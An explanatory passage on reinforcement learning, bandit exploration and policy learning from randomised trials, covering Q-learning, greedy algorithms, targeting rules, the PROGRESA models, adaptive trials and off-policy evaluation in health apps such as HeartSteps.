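In a bandit, today's action does not affect tomorrow's state. A reminder might, if it annoys the user enough to ignore the next one. Reinforcement learning covers such cases, and Q-learning is one of its basic methods. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the system receives a reward r and moves to state s', it changes the entry to

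Q(s, a) + α × [r + δ × (largest Q in state s') − Q(s, a)],

where δ is the discount factor and α is the step size. The update uses the best next action in the table, which may differ from the one the system goes on to take. The system can therefore act at random and still learn the values of the best policy.

Christopher Watkins outlined a proof in 1989 that Q-learning's table converges to the true values. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) traces the later versions of the proof, which allow more irregular updates and give the rate of convergence. The lecture notes *Q-Learning* give two conditions for convergence when the number of states and actions is finite.

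- For each state and action, the step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A step of 1/n on the nth visit qualifies. A constant step of 0.1 would keep reacting to noise forever. Steps of 1/n² add up to only about 1.64, which may be too little to correct a bad starting value.
- The system must visit every pair of state and action infinitely often.

The second condition is stronger than overlap because it also requires states to keep recurring. An ε-greedy system with a constant ε meets this condition if random choices can take it from any state to any other. A firm that can go bankrupt does not, because after bankruptcy it never returns to its earlier states.

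Q-learning's guarantee is that its estimates converge to the true values of all actions, good and bad. To reduce regret as well, the system can set ε to 1/n on the nth visit to a state. The expected number of random choices is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit but reaches only about 14 after a million visits. The estimates for rarely chosen actions will therefore be very poor for a very long time.

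### Twenty correct choices in a row

Suppose a task gives a reward only after 20 correct choices between two buttons, and any mistake restarts it. A system that presses buttons at random succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 episodes on average. With 50 choices, it would need about 10¹⁵ episodes.

Osband and colleagues describe a diver who starts at the top left of a square grid with N rows and drops one row each period, moving left or right. At the bottom right is a chest, which is equally likely to hold treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1. Each step to the right along the diagonal gives a reward of −0.01/N. The diver must learn which button means right in each cell, and can open the chest only by taking N consecutive steps to the right.

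Adding random steps to a greedy policy is even worse here than pressing buttons at random. The unopened chest is worth nothing on average and the steps towards it cost a little, so once the diver knows the buttons, the greedy policy always goes left. With ε = 0.1, each step to the right has a probability of 0.05, and 20 of them in a row would take about 10²⁶ episodes. A diver that explores only when the next step itself will be informative also fails, because once it knows what the first button does, pressing that button again teaches it nothing and costs money.

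Randomised value functions randomise once per episode instead of once per step. Before each dive, the system draws a complete set of values that is plausible given its data, then acts greedily on those values until the dive ends. In about half of the draws, the chest holds treasure, and the diver heads right at every cell where it has learned how to. For N = 20, the expected learning times compare as follows.

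| Method | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Best possible | About 10 |
| Assume treasure until proved wrong | At most 20 |
| Randomised value functions | At most about 40 |
| Random button presses | About 1,000,000 |
| No exploration, or only for immediate information | Probably never |

In larger problems a system can't list every plausible set of values. Osband and colleagues instead add random noise to the recorded outcomes and refit the value function before each episode. The noise averages out where data are plentiful, so the fit hardly changes there, but it can change a lot where data are scarce. Because the value of a state includes the value of what can follow it, uncertainty about a later state also changes the values of the states that lead to it. For problems small enough to list every state, Osband and colleagues prove that regret, averaged over a prior, grows with the square root of the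 number of episodes.

Randomising once per episode complicates the propensities because the 20 choices in a dive all depend on one draw. As a result, 1,000 dives provide closer to 1,000 random assignments than to 20,000. The log should record the draw, or enough information to recreate it.

Drawing less often does not always help. Mohammadi (2026), in *Learning to bid and bundle*, simulates an online florist that bids for search advertising without knowing how clicks respond to its bids. A florist that acts on its best estimate can stop bidding permanently, like the advertiser who believed that advertising did nothing. In one test, the florist's prior belief gave only a 2% chance that clicks respond well. It placed its first bid after 50 seasons on average when it made one random draw per selling season, but after about three when it made a new draw every period. Frequent draws help the florist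 because a single bid is informative, whereas the diver needs 20 consistent steps and so benefits from keeping the same draw.

Random steps can still be good enough when episodes are very easy to generate. The programs that learned Atari games and Go used simple exploration and made up for it with enormous amounts of simulated play, which a clinic or a shop cannot do.

### When greedy choices are informative anyway

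Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, show when a purely greedy system succeeds, for any finite set of possible reward functions. The system fails exactly when the true reward function has a decoy. A decoy is another function in the set that correctly predicts the reward of the action it ranks best, although a different action is truly better.

For the firm that only ever charged $10, true demand was 70 − 2p and the line 100 − 5p was a decoy. If 100 − 5p were the true line and the firm had to choose between the same two lines, there would be no decoy, because a firm that wrongly believed 70 − 2p would charge $17.50, expect to sell 35 units, sell 12.5, and discover its mistake.

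When a problem has a decoy, a greedy system that starts with one sample of each action has a positive probability of choosing the decoy's action forever. Even if that probability is tiny, it makes expected regret grow in proportion to time. Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost every linear bandit whose state does not change. When the state changes from one decision to the next, greedy choice can succeed or fail.

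*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) gives a condition under which always choosing the option that currently looks best works without added exploration. Suppose a clinic chooses between two treatments, and the benefit of each is a weighted sum of the patient's recorded traits. The clinic always gives each patient the treatment that looks better for them. Its current estimates therefore divide the possible patients into two groups, one for each treatment. The condition requires that, whatever the estimates are, each group contain patients varied enough to estimate every weight. Both treatments then keep getting informative patients, and regret after T patients is of order log T, the best possible rate. If patients have two independent traits, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the paper's bound guarantees each treatment at least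 a quarter of the patients.

The condition is more restrictive than it sounds because it rules out a constant term. If the model allows one treatment to be better by the same amount for everybody, the estimates can favour it for every possible patient, and the clinic then stops using the other. The estimates also rely on the linear model to compare treatments across different kinds of patient, because each kind gets only one treatment at any given time, with propensities of 0 and 1.

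Bastani and colleagues cite a later test on 524 public datasets, in which greedy choice had lower regret than a range of bandit methods on more than 400. Since a designer can't know in advance whether patients are varied enough to make exploration unnecessary, they propose an algorithm called Greedy-First. It starts greedily, checks whether the data for each treatment are becoming varied fast enough, and begins to explore only if they are not.

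Stock levels can play the same role as patients' traits. *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Finite Inventories*, by den Boer and Zwart, studies sellers of goods such as hotel rooms, which lose their value if nobody buys them in time. Suppose a hotel has one room left and two evenings to sell it, with one possible customer each evening, who books with probability 1 − p/200 at a price of p dollars. On the last evening the best price is $100, which brings in $50 on average. A sale on the first evening gives up that $50, so the best price then is $125. A hotel that always charges whatever price its estimates suggest is best will therefore charge two different prices, which is enough to learn a straight demand line.

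With two rooms and two evenings, selling a room on the first evening still leaves one for the second, so the best price is $100 on both evenings and no longer varies. A seller with unlimited stock is in the same situation, and its regret is at least of order √T. With limited stock, den Boer and Zwart get regret of order log² T over T selling seasons from a policy that departs from the price that looks best only occasionally, in the last period of a season. They warn that when stock and demand are both very large, changing stock levels no longer seem to move the price enough for learning, and the known methods for that case experiment deliberately.

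### When a system can see what it did not do

In *Data-Driven Merton's Strategies via Policy Randomization*, Dai, Dong and colleagues point out that an investor too small to affect prices can calculate the result of any portfolio from published prices without holding it, so random trades bring no new information. They still randomise because their learning algorithm improves a strategy by comparing random variations on it, and it stops working if the variations shrink to nothing. The average of the best random strategy is the best non-random strategy, so the investor can recover the latter at the end.

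Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, extend this idea to problems with changing states. For example, a shop decides each day how much to order. Its stock depends on its orders, but customers' demand changes independently of them. If the shop observes demand, and knows how orders and demand together determine its stock and profit, it can replay last month's demand under any ordering policy, so each day's data helps it evaluate every policy, whichever one it was following.

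For such problems, the paper proves the first general bounds on regret for methods that only exploit. When the number of possible states is finite, the regret is at most of order

H² × |Ξ| × √K,

up to logarithms, where K is the number of episodes, H is the number of steps in each, and |Ξ| is the number of states that the outside process can take. The number of possible stock levels and order sizes does not matter. In its simulations, the greedy method also had lower regret than versions that explored through optimism.

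Liang and colleagues show that their result depends on the knowledge they assume. If the shop doesn't know how its stock evolves or how its profit depends on its actions, then for every exploitation-only method there is a problem on which regret grows in proportion to K. The result may also not apply to a shop that records only its sales. When it sells out of 5 units, it can't tell whether customers wanted 6 or 60, so what it learns about demand depends on what it ordered. If it also sets prices, demand is no longer an outside process, because the prices affect it.

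### People who explore only for themselves

Users of a shopping site or an AI system often experiment on their own. For example, someone who wants a good picture may try several prompts and share the results. If thousands of people each explore a little for their own benefit, a platform might hope to need no deliberate exploration of its own.

Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, prove that this usually fails. Their model has two options with unknown success rates. Each person sees all earlier results and makes m choices in a row, planning them perfectly but giving no weight to the people who come later. Each choice takes a little effort, and people may skip a turn. For every pair of starting beliefs the model allows, people have a positive probability of abandoning the better option after a limited number of tries, so expected regret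 grows in proportion to the number of people. This holds whether people care about their total successes, their best result or their worst, as long as the effort is small enough.

People who choose several times will try an option that looks worse only if good results could change one of their later choices. Suppose each person chooses five times between two options. The first seems to work 60% of the time, and before anyone tries the second, every success rate for it is considered equally likely. If the second option fails on its first three tries, its estimated rate falls to 20%. Even four successes in a row would then raise the estimate only to about 56%, so nobody has a reason to try it again as long as the first option's estimate stays near 60%. If the second option really works 70% of the time, there is about a 2.7% chance that its first three tries fail and people permanently abandon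 the better option.

With 50 choices each, it would take 33 failures in a row to put people off in the same way. The paper's lower bound on the probability of failure also falls exponentially as m grows, though how fast the true probability falls is an open question. One exception is when people can't skip turns and care only about their best result. After one success they have nothing more to gain, so they are indifferent between the options, and if they choose at random from then on, those choices provide exploration.

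Unlike the clinic's patients, these people all want the same thing and face the same two options, so only a change in their shared beliefs can change which option looks better. If their tastes varied enough, some of them would keep choosing the second option because it suited them, and later users could learn from their results.

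## Trials that compare treatments and trials that inform a rule

Users who explore only for themselves may all abandon the better option. A randomised trial prevents this by assigning users to options in advance. But trials usually report an average effect, which can be a poor guide for deciding whom to treat.

Suppose a job-training course raises an outcome by 3 for people who have been out of work for years and lowers it by 2 for people who lost a job recently, perhaps because the course leaves them less time to apply for jobs. Each group makes up half of all jobseekers. A standard trial finds an average effect of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, so the agency enrols everyone.

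In each state where a rule treats people, its gain is the share of people in that state times the effect of treatment there. The rule's total gain is the sum across those states, so one trial can give the gain from all four possible rules.

| Who takes the course | Average gain per jobseeker |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| Everybody | 0.5 |
| The long-term unemployed only | 1.5 |
| Recent job-losers only | −1.0 |

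The best rule gains three times as much as enrolling everyone. To find it, the agency needs to know the sign of the effect in each state. If the course costs something, the agency needs to know whether each effect exceeds the cost, and if places are limited, it needs to rank the states by their effects. How badly people would do without the course doesn't matter for any of these choices, although programmes often select people on that basis.

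### How many people the rule needs

Suppose a trial has N participants, half of them treated, and the outcome has a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the average effect is then 2σ/√N. The effect in each of the two states is estimated from half as many people, so its standard error is √2 times as large. Taking the difference between the two estimates multiplies the standard error by √2 again, giving 4σ/√N, twice that of the average effect. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many people.

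With σ = 10, a trial needs about 12,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.5 at the 5% significance level. It needs about 50,000 to detect a difference of 0.5 in the effect between the states.

This calculation is less of an obstacle to finding rules than it seems, although it often discourages people from looking for them. If the average effect is 0.5 and the difference is also 0.5, the effects are 0.75 and 0.25, so a free course should go to everybody. In two equal states the effects have opposite signs only if the difference is more than twice the average, and a difference that large is at least as easy to detect as the average. In the example the difference is 5, and about 500 people are enough. The fourfold sample matters when the course has a cost between 0.25 and 0.75, or when there are many states with few people in each.

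Choosing a rule also doesn't require statistical significance. Suppose the trial has only 200 people and the agency enrols whichever group has a positive estimate. The average effect is 0.5 and its estimate has a standard error of 1.4, so most analysts would call the trial inconclusive. The estimated effect has the wrong sign about 7% of the time for the long-term unemployed and about 16% of the time for recent job-losers. Even with those mistakes, the agency's rule gains about 1.24 on average, more than twice the gain from enrolling everyone.

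### Choosing the rule with the highest estimated welfare

The agency can inspect each estimate when there are only two states, but using age, education and past earnings may create thousands of states, most with very few people in them. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017), in *Who should be treated?*, propose scoring whole rules instead of making a separate estimate for each state.

1. List the rules that the agency could adopt, such as every rule of the form "enrol people whose past earnings are below c".
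2. For each rule, find the people in the trial whose random assignment happened to match what the rule would have given them.
3. Average their outcomes, weighting each person by one over the probability of the assignment they received.
4. Adopt the rule with the highest average.

The weights are the same as those for the walking app, and they let one trial replace a separate trial of every rule on the list. The main advantage, as Athey and Wager (2017) point out in *Efficient Policy Learning*, is that this approach can find a nearly best rule even when the data are too limited to describe how the effect varies from person to person.

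The list of rules has to be limited, though. Kitagawa and Tetenov measure its richness by its VC dimension, v, the largest number of people whom the rules on the list can divide into treated and untreated in every possible way. A list of cut-offs on past earnings has v = 1. It can treat the poorer of two people alone but never the richer alone. The expected loss, compared with the best rule on the list, is at most a constant times

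(M/κ) × √(v/n),

where n is the number of people in the trial, M is the range of the outcome and κ is the smallest probability with which the trial gave anyone either treatment. Halving this bound takes four times as many people. Moving from a fair coin to a 10% chance of treatment makes it five times as large. No other method can improve on the 1/√n rate in the worst case. Without any limit on the list, the worst-case loss need not shrink at all when a characteristic is continuous, because the ideal rule might switch back and forth between nearly identical people.

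Kitagawa and Tetenov apply the method to a large American trial of job training, choosing rules that assign people to training based on their years of education and their earnings before the programme. The outcome is earnings over the following 30 months, less $774 for each person assigned to training.

| Rule | Share treated | Estimated gain per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | $385 |
| Whoever a linear regression predicts will benefit | 96% | $466 |
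| Best pair of cut-offs, one for education and one for earnings | 83% | $687 |
| Best cut-off on a weighted sum of the two | 90% | $712 |
| Whoever a flexible regression predicts will benefit | 69% | $1,257 |

The last figure looks best but is the least reliable. If a treatment had no effect in any of ten equal groups, an analyst who treated the groups with positive estimates would still report a gain of about 0.4 of a group's standard error per person, purely by chance. More flexible rules fit more of this chance variation. Even for the pair of cut-offs, the 95% interval runs from −$71 to $1,445, so the trial does not show clearly how much targeting gains over treating everyone.

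This method needs the trial's propensities, and it assumes that future applicants will respond like the participants. Athey and Wager relax the first requirement. They give each person a score that estimates the effect of treatment on that person:

score = (predicted outcome if treated − predicted outcome if not) + correction.

The correction is the person's actual outcome minus the predicted outcome for the treatment they got, divided by the probability of that treatment, and its sign is reversed for untreated people. Suppose a model predicts 12 with treatment and 10 without, and a treated person with a propensity of 0.5 ends up at 15. The predicted effect is 2 and the correction is (15 − 12)/0.5 = 6, so the score is 8. One person's score is very noisy, but averages of these scores are accurate if either the predictions or the propensities are right. In a trial the propensities are known,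 so a poor outcome model adds noise but no bias.

The agency then picks the rule that treats the people with the highest total score. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) observes that this changes the scores but not the step of choosing among rules. For large samples the loss again shrinks like √(v/n), even when the analyst has to estimate the propensities. Outside a trial, the method still requires either that nothing unrecorded affected both treatment and outcome or that the data contain a valid instrument. It may need an instrument inside a trial too. If patients will follow a doctor's prescription more faithfully than they followed a random assignment, the effect of being assigned the drug in the trial won't predict the effect of prescribing it in the clinic.

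### Testing a subsidy that nobody has paid

Both methods choose who gets a treatment, but they can't estimate the value of one that the trial did not include. In 1998 Mexico began a trial of PROGRESA, a programme that paid mothers in poor villages if their children attended school. The government drew 320 villages at random to start that year, and another 186 waited almost two years. The payments rose with the child's grade, but every village in the programme had the same schedule. Comparing the two groups shows the effect of that schedule, but gives no direct evidence on what would happen if the government moved money from primary to secondary school.

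Economists fill this gap with structural models, which describe how people make choices and predict what they would choose under untried conditions. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, studied a programme that paid families when their children attended school. They fitted a model of family decisions using only families that had received no payment. A child at school gives up wages, so a payment for attendance should work like a fall in the child's wage. Todd and Wolpin used differences in wages between families to predict the programme's effect, then checked the prediction against the trial.

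For girls aged 12 to 15, the model predicted that the payments would raise attendance by about 10 percentage points, and the trial's estimates ranged from 8 to 10. For boys it predicted an effect of similar size, but the trial's estimates were smaller and mostly not significant. The model still came within a point of boys' actual attendance in the villages with payments, so a check on attendance levels alone would have missed the error. It tended to underestimate attendance without payments by a few points, so an exaggerated effect could bring its prediction with payments close to the right level.

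Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, object to using the experiment only as a check. A peso paid for attendance may affect a family differently from a peso of lost wages, and data from before the programme can't show whether it does. They fitted their model to boys in both groups of villages and let the two effects differ. The coefficient on the grant was about four times as large as the one on wages, and a statistical test firmly rejected equality.

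The full model gives an average effect on enrolment of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 5 in the trial. A version fitted to the control villages alone, with the two effects forced to be equal, predicted 3.1. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the full model was fitted to data that include the villages with grants. The test of whether the two effects are equal is better evidence that the trial added information the older data could not provide.

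Both teams then simulated a programme that costs the same but pays nothing for the lower grades and more for the higher ones. Attanasio and colleagues predict that this would nearly double the effect on enrolment. Todd and Wolpin predict that it would increase the gain in years of schooling by about a quarter. These are different measures, but the models also make different assumptions about families. In Todd and Wolpin's model, money for a younger child helps parents keep an older one at school, so ending the primary grants would remove some of that help. Attanasio and colleagues' model treats each child separately. The trial can't show which assumption is right, because it never varied the grants for one age group while holding the other's fixed. Giving randomly chosen villages different grant schedules could have settled the question.

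A model can also help researchers find an effect that an average hides. *Structural Modelling in Policymaking* (Attanasio and Blair, 2018) describes a worry that village shopkeepers would raise prices once families had PROGRESA money. Comparisons of average prices found no change. A later model of how shops set prices predicted larger discounts for bulk purchases, and the trial's data showed higher prices for small quantities and lower prices for large ones. As with the training course, two opposite effects had nearly cancelled out in the average, but people who could afford only small amounts paid more.

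Beyond the tested schedule, these predictions depend on assumptions about what families want, what they expect and how they trade off one child against another. Todd and Wolpin, in their later survey, therefore suggest fitting a model without one arm of the trial, checking its predictions against that arm, and then refitting it to all the data. This catches some bad models, but a model that passes this check on the schedule the government tried can still be wrong about a very different one.

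### Randomising again at each stage

Some rules must also specify what to do if the first treatment fails. Suppose a clinic can begin with medication or counselling. Medication works for 60% of patients and counselling for 50%, so an ordinary trial favours medication. But when medication fails, the best follow-up works for only 20% of the remaining patients. When counselling fails, switching to medication works for 50%. Starting with medication therefore helps 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68% of patients in the end, and starting with counselling helps 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%.

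In 2005 the statistician Susan Murphy set out a design for such problems, now known as a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial. The clinic randomises every patient between the two first treatments. After some weeks it records who has responded, then randomises those who have not between the available follow-ups. The analysis works backwards, as Q-learning does. For each first treatment, it finds the best follow-up for patients who did not respond. It then compares the first treatments, assuming that those patients get the best follow-up.

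Running one trial of first treatments and another of follow-ups would not reliably give the same result. Patients who volunteer for a trial after counselling has failed may differ from all those for whom it fails, and counselling may itself change how they respond to medication. The second random draw removes the need to assume these problems away. It can't help with patients who drop out before the second draw, and numbers fall quickly. Of 400 patients, 200 begin with counselling, about 100 do not respond, and 50 get each follow-up. A success rate of 50% among 50 people has a standard error of 7 points. (Some health apps go much further and randomise hundreds of decisions for one person.)

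In this design, treatment depends on the patient's own progress, but the odds of each random assignment are fixed from the start, whereas an adaptive trial changes those odds in response to other patients' outcomes.

### Perturbing the rule itself

A rule often has a number in it, such as a price, a cut-off or the share of people to treat. An experimenter can raise that number slightly in some places and lower it slightly in others, and measure the slope of the outcome, rather than compare two distant values. Viviano and Rudder (2020), in *Policy design in experiments with unknown interference*, developed such a design for treatments that spread from person to person, and tried it with an organisation that phones farmers in Pakistan with local weather forecasts. Farmers pass forecasts on, so the experiment should help the organisation choose what share β of them to call.

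1. Pair up large regions that are similar to each other and have little contact.
2. In one region of each pair, call each farmer with probability β + η. In the other, use β − η.
3. Survey farmers in both regions, and subtract each region's average before the experiment if it is available.
4. Divide the difference between the two regions by 2η. This estimates the slope, the change in the average outcome for each unit increase in β.
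5. Raise β if the slope shows an improvement, lower it if the slope shows harm, and repeat.

If the size of the nudge, η, is too large, the slope is measured over too wide a range, and if it is too small, dividing by η amplifies the survey noise. Viviano and Rudder recommend shrinking η at the rate n^(−1/3), where n is the number of people surveyed per region. In Pakistan they used nudges of 10 percentage points, and estimates from 5-point nudges were much noisier.

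The outcome was an index of how far farmers' temperature predictions were from the professional forecast, so lower is better. Around β = 50%, with 12 regions at 40% and 13 at 60%, the slope was −4.00 (p = 0.02). Around 70%, it was −0.31 (p = 0.41). Viviano and Rudder conclude that 70% is close to the best share, and that calling 70% instead of everyone would save about $1 million a year if the service reached all of Pakistan's farmers.

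A standard comparison between farmers who got calls and farmers in the same region who did not would have shown a direct effect of only −0.90 around 50%. The rest of the slope comes from farmers who heard the forecast from others. Adding half the estimated spillover on each group to the direct effect gives −3.9, close to the measured slope.

The case for stopping at 70% is weaker than the case for going beyond 50%. The programme covered 287,000 farmers, but the two slopes were estimated from the survey answers of 259 and 583 of them. Viviano and Rudder warn that failing to detect a slope is evidence of an optimum only if the test is powerful enough. They also had no survey from before the calls began, so they had to assume that the regions would otherwise have had the same averages. The second wave began four months after the first, when forecasts may have been more or less useful than before.

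When a trial goes through several rounds, step 5 has another problem. If a region's own results determine its next β, a region might receive more calls because it had a good year for reasons unrelated to the calls. Viviano and Rudder avoid this by updating each pair of regions with the slope from a different pair.

Stefan Wager and Kuang Xu proposed a related method in 2021 for a single market, such as a delivery platform that wants to know what to pay its workers. The platform randomly raises or lowers each worker's pay by a few cents. These changes cancel out across workers and barely disturb the market. Comparing the two groups shows how slightly higher pay affects people's willingness to work. Raising everyone's pay would also bring in more workers and leave fewer jobs for each. The comparison can't measure this effect, so the platform estimates it with a model of the market. The platform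 then moves the general rate of pay in the direction of the estimated slope. Viviano and Rudder note that this method needs a market with very many participants and does not cover spillovers between friends or neighbours.

The slope also depends on which numbers the experimenter nudges. For the training course, let p₁ be the chance that a long-term unemployed person gets a place and p₂ the chance for someone who recently lost a job. Nudging both together gives a slope of 0.5, which leads back to enrolling everyone. Nudging them separately gives slopes of 1.5 for p₁ and −1 for p₂, which lead to the best rule. A gradient experiment can improve only the rule it starts from, and only as far as the nearest local maximum.

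### Moving people to better treatments during the trial

A fixed trial of the training course would keep enrolling recent job-losers until the end, at a cost of 2 each. Stefano Caria and co-authors ran a trial in Jordan that they adjusted along the way. Working with the International Rescue Committee, they offered about 3,770 Syrian refugees and Jordanian jobseekers a small cash grant, information about job applications, psychological support for job search, or nothing. They divided participants into 16 groups by nationality, sex, education and work experience to learn which treatment suited each group.

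Their method, which they called a tempered Thompson algorithm, used Thompson's scheme within each group for 80% of participants and assigned the other 20% evenly across the four options. Every option therefore kept a probability of at least 5% in every group, however bad its results. The model also shared information across the 16 groups, because estimates based on a few hundred people per group, spread over four options, would otherwise have been very noisy.

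The algorithm measured success by whether participants had a job six weeks later. At that point all the treatments had small effects, and targeting raised employment by about 1 percentage point, a relative increase of a fifth. After four months, though, cash had a sizable effect on refugees' employment and earnings. A trial can adapt only to results that have arrived, so it may assign fewer people to treatments that take longer to work. Because the Jordan trial guaranteed that a share of assignments would be random, the treatments could still be compared on outcomes that the algorithm had not used.

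Adapting helps less when individual results are very noisy. In *Bandit Algorithms for Policy Learning*, Kitagawa and Rowley (2024) simulated an adaptive version of the American job-training trial. Their algorithm keeps a weight on each candidate rule, assigns each new participant by a weighted vote of the rules, and raises the weights of rules whose recommendations turn out well. They found only limited gains, because people with the same recorded characteristics responded so differently that the algorithm was slow to tell good rules from bad.

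*Reinforcing RCTs with Multiple Priors while Learning about External Validity* (Finan and Pouzo, 2022) presents a method for shortening trials. The method starts from several sources of prior evidence, such as earlier trials and expert forecasts, and weights each by how well it fits the incoming data. In a simulation based on a real fundraising experiment, it stopped the trial in a third of the time with no significant increase in mistakes. It must keep experimenting, however, because reweighting the sources cannot correct a false belief about a treatment that nobody tries.

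### Why ordinary averages go wrong

Suppose an agency compares a new programme with an old one whose results it already knows, and the two are in fact equally good. Monthly earnings have a standard deviation of $1,000. In the first batch, 100 of 200 people get the new programme. If those 100 earn more on average than the old programme's average, 180 of the next 200 get the new programme, and if they earn less, 20 do.

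The 180 new results then dilute a lucky first batch, while only 20 dilute an unlucky one. The overall average therefore understates the new programme by about $19 in expectation. The table shows how much of the final estimate comes from the first batch under three ways of weighting people.

| Weight on each person | First batch's share if it did well | First batch's share if it did badly | Average error |
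|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 36% | 83% | −$19 |
| One over the propensity | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One over the square root of the propensity | 43% | 69% | −$11 |

Weighting by one over the propensity removes the bias, because the second batch counts the same whether 20 or 180 people got the new programme, but it doesn't justify the usual confidence interval. If the new programme does well in the first batch, 180 people get it in the second, and their average has a standard error of $75. If it does badly, only 20 people get it, and the standard error is $224. The noise in the second half of the estimate therefore depends on the luck in the first half, and the total error does not follow the bell curve that the interval is based on. A larger trial doesn't fix this when the two programmes are equally good, because chance still decides which one gets most of the second batch.

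Ordinary confidence intervals can be badly unreliable when researchers have many chances to stop or change a trial in response to its results. If an agency checks the results at five evenly spaced times and stops as soon as the difference looks significant, the final 95% interval excludes the truth about 14% of the time when there is no real difference.

In 2021 Vitor Hadad and co-authors proposed weights that make each batch contribute the same amount of random error to the weighted sum, whatever happened in earlier batches. In the example, each person's weight is one over the square root of the propensity. A 95% interval based on the weighted sum then contains the true value 95% of the time, with a margin of about $118 after a good first batch and $192 after a bad one. The estimate still has some bias, which shrinks in larger samples. For real trials, Hadad and co-authors combine these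 weights with the same kind of score that Athey and Wager use, and prove that the intervals become accurate as the trial grows, provided that no treatment's probability falls too quickly.

The alternative is to change how the trial assigns people, so that ordinary averages work again. Budhaditya Halder, Shubhayan Pan and Koulik Khamaru showed in 2025 that increasing the variance of the draws in Thompson's scheme by a logarithmic factor makes the number of people who get each treatment predictable enough for the usual averages to follow a bell curve. Regret rises by only a logarithmic factor. This suits an agency that wants simple analysis and can choose its algorithm in advance. For a trial that has already finished, only reweighting is available, and it works only if someone logged the propensities and none of them was zero.

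### Too few designs

The economist Ricardo Hausmann's more basic complaint is that a trial slowly tests two or three designs, when "most social interventions have millions of design possibilities" (quoted in Aid Thoughts' *The difficulty of getting good feedback*). His example is a trial that gives tablets to 150 of 300 schools, all in the same way, and finds no effect. He would instead give teachers immediate feedback on what their pupils had learned, let every teacher try different software and methods, and spread whatever worked.

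Aid Thoughts, a blog on development economics, replies that this depends on feedback few people have. A health ministry may have to wait for a household survey to find out whether anything changed, and a trial adds little to that wait. Teachers who see results quickly may still attribute them to the wrong cause.

Even with perfect measurement, there would be a selection problem. Suppose 300 teachers try 300 equally good methods, and chance moves each class's average by about 0.1 standard deviations. The best class will then appear to be about 0.29 standard deviations above average, which most education researchers would consider an impressive effect. The teacher with the best results may also be the best teacher. To find out whether the method works, someone has to give it to other teachers chosen at random. Aid Thoughts recommends letting teachers experiment freely and then running such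 a trial.

Trials can also test more designs than Hausmann's example suggests. If the tablet programme has ten features that can each be on or off, there are 1,024 versions. If a separate coin toss decides each feature in each of the 300 schools, the trial can estimate the average effect of all ten, comparing about 150 schools that have a given feature with about 150 that don't. Such a trial is poor at finding features that work only in combination. There are 45 pairs of features, and detecting an interaction as large as a main effect takes four times as many schools, for the same reason as with the two states.

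Hausmann argues that such combinations are what matter, so good designs are scattered among poor ones. If so, the objection also applies to gradient experiments, which move towards the best design near their starting point, and to structural models, which have to assume how outcomes vary between the designs already tried. It is much weaker against a rule with one or two numbers in it, such as the share of farmers to call, because the outcome probably changes smoothly with those numbers and a few well-placed trials can map most of the relationship.

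## Randomised decisions in health apps and recommender systems

An organisation that finishes a trial usually adopts the best rule and stops randomising. If people respond differently a year later, analysts can't tell from its new records how another rule would do. Some health apps and recommender systems avoid this problem by randomising some of their decisions for as long as they run and logging the propensity each time. Analysts can then keep evaluating untried rules, as they would with data from a trial.

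### Estimating a new rule's value from an old log

Suppose an app sends a message every morning and records whether its user goes for a walk. Each line of its log contains the state S, the message A, the result R (1 for a walk, 0 for none) and the propensity p of the message it sent. Let π(A | S) be the probability that a new rule would send the same message in that state. The same weights that Kitagawa and Tetenov used to score rules from a trial give the inverse-propensity estimate of the new rule's value over n mornings:

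(1/n) × the sum of [π(A | S) / p] × R.

If the new rule always picks the same message in a given state, π is 1 on mornings when the app sent that message and 0 on the rest, so a matching message with a propensity of 0.05 gets a weight of 20. The estimate is right on average without any model of how users respond, as long as one morning's message doesn't affect later mornings.

The large weights make the estimate imprecise. Suppose the app has sent a stretching message on a random 5% of mornings, and an analyst wants to know what would happen if it sent that message every day. Out of 10,000 mornings, only the 500 or so with the message count. If the message works 40% of the time, the estimate has a standard error of 0.028, compared with 0.005 if the app had sent the message on all 10,000 mornings. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n reduces the error to 0.022, because the estimate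 then depends less on how many mornings happened to get the message.

A new rule is easier to evaluate if it rarely differs from the current one. If the new rule sends the stretching message only on the 10% of mornings when it rains, and every message works 40% of the time, the standard error is 0.010.

If the app had never randomised and never sent the stretching message, overlap would fail and we could not evaluate that rule from the app's log. The formula would still produce a number, but it would count every rainy morning as a failure, so a rule worth 0.40 would appear to be worth 0.36. We could conclude from the log only that the rule's value is between 0.36 and 0.46.

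When early messages change later responses, the analyst has to match whole sequences of decisions and multiply the weights of the individual decisions. With two equally likely options, five decisions in a row match a given plan one time in 32, so a matching sequence gets a weight of 32. Over hundreds of decisions, practically no sequence matches. Health researchers therefore often begin with the narrower question of how one message affects behaviour in the next half hour.

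### The first HeartSteps trial

Behavioural theories are rarely detailed enough to predict when a message will help. *Micro-randomized trials* (Klasnja and colleagues, 2015) proposed a design for testing this experimentally. A micro-randomised trial randomises each person again at every decision, often hundreds of times.

*Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (Yu and Qian, 2024) describes the first trial of HeartSteps, a walking app. The trial followed 37 sedentary adults for 42 days and counted their steps with a wristband. Five times a day, at times the participants had chosen, the app sent a walking suggestion with probability 0.3, a suggestion to stand up or stretch with probability 0.3, and nothing with probability 0.4. That makes 210 decisions per person and 7,770 in all, including times when the app sent nothing because the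 person was driving or already walking.

The main outcome was the number of steps in the half hour after each decision, compared with a baseline of 253.

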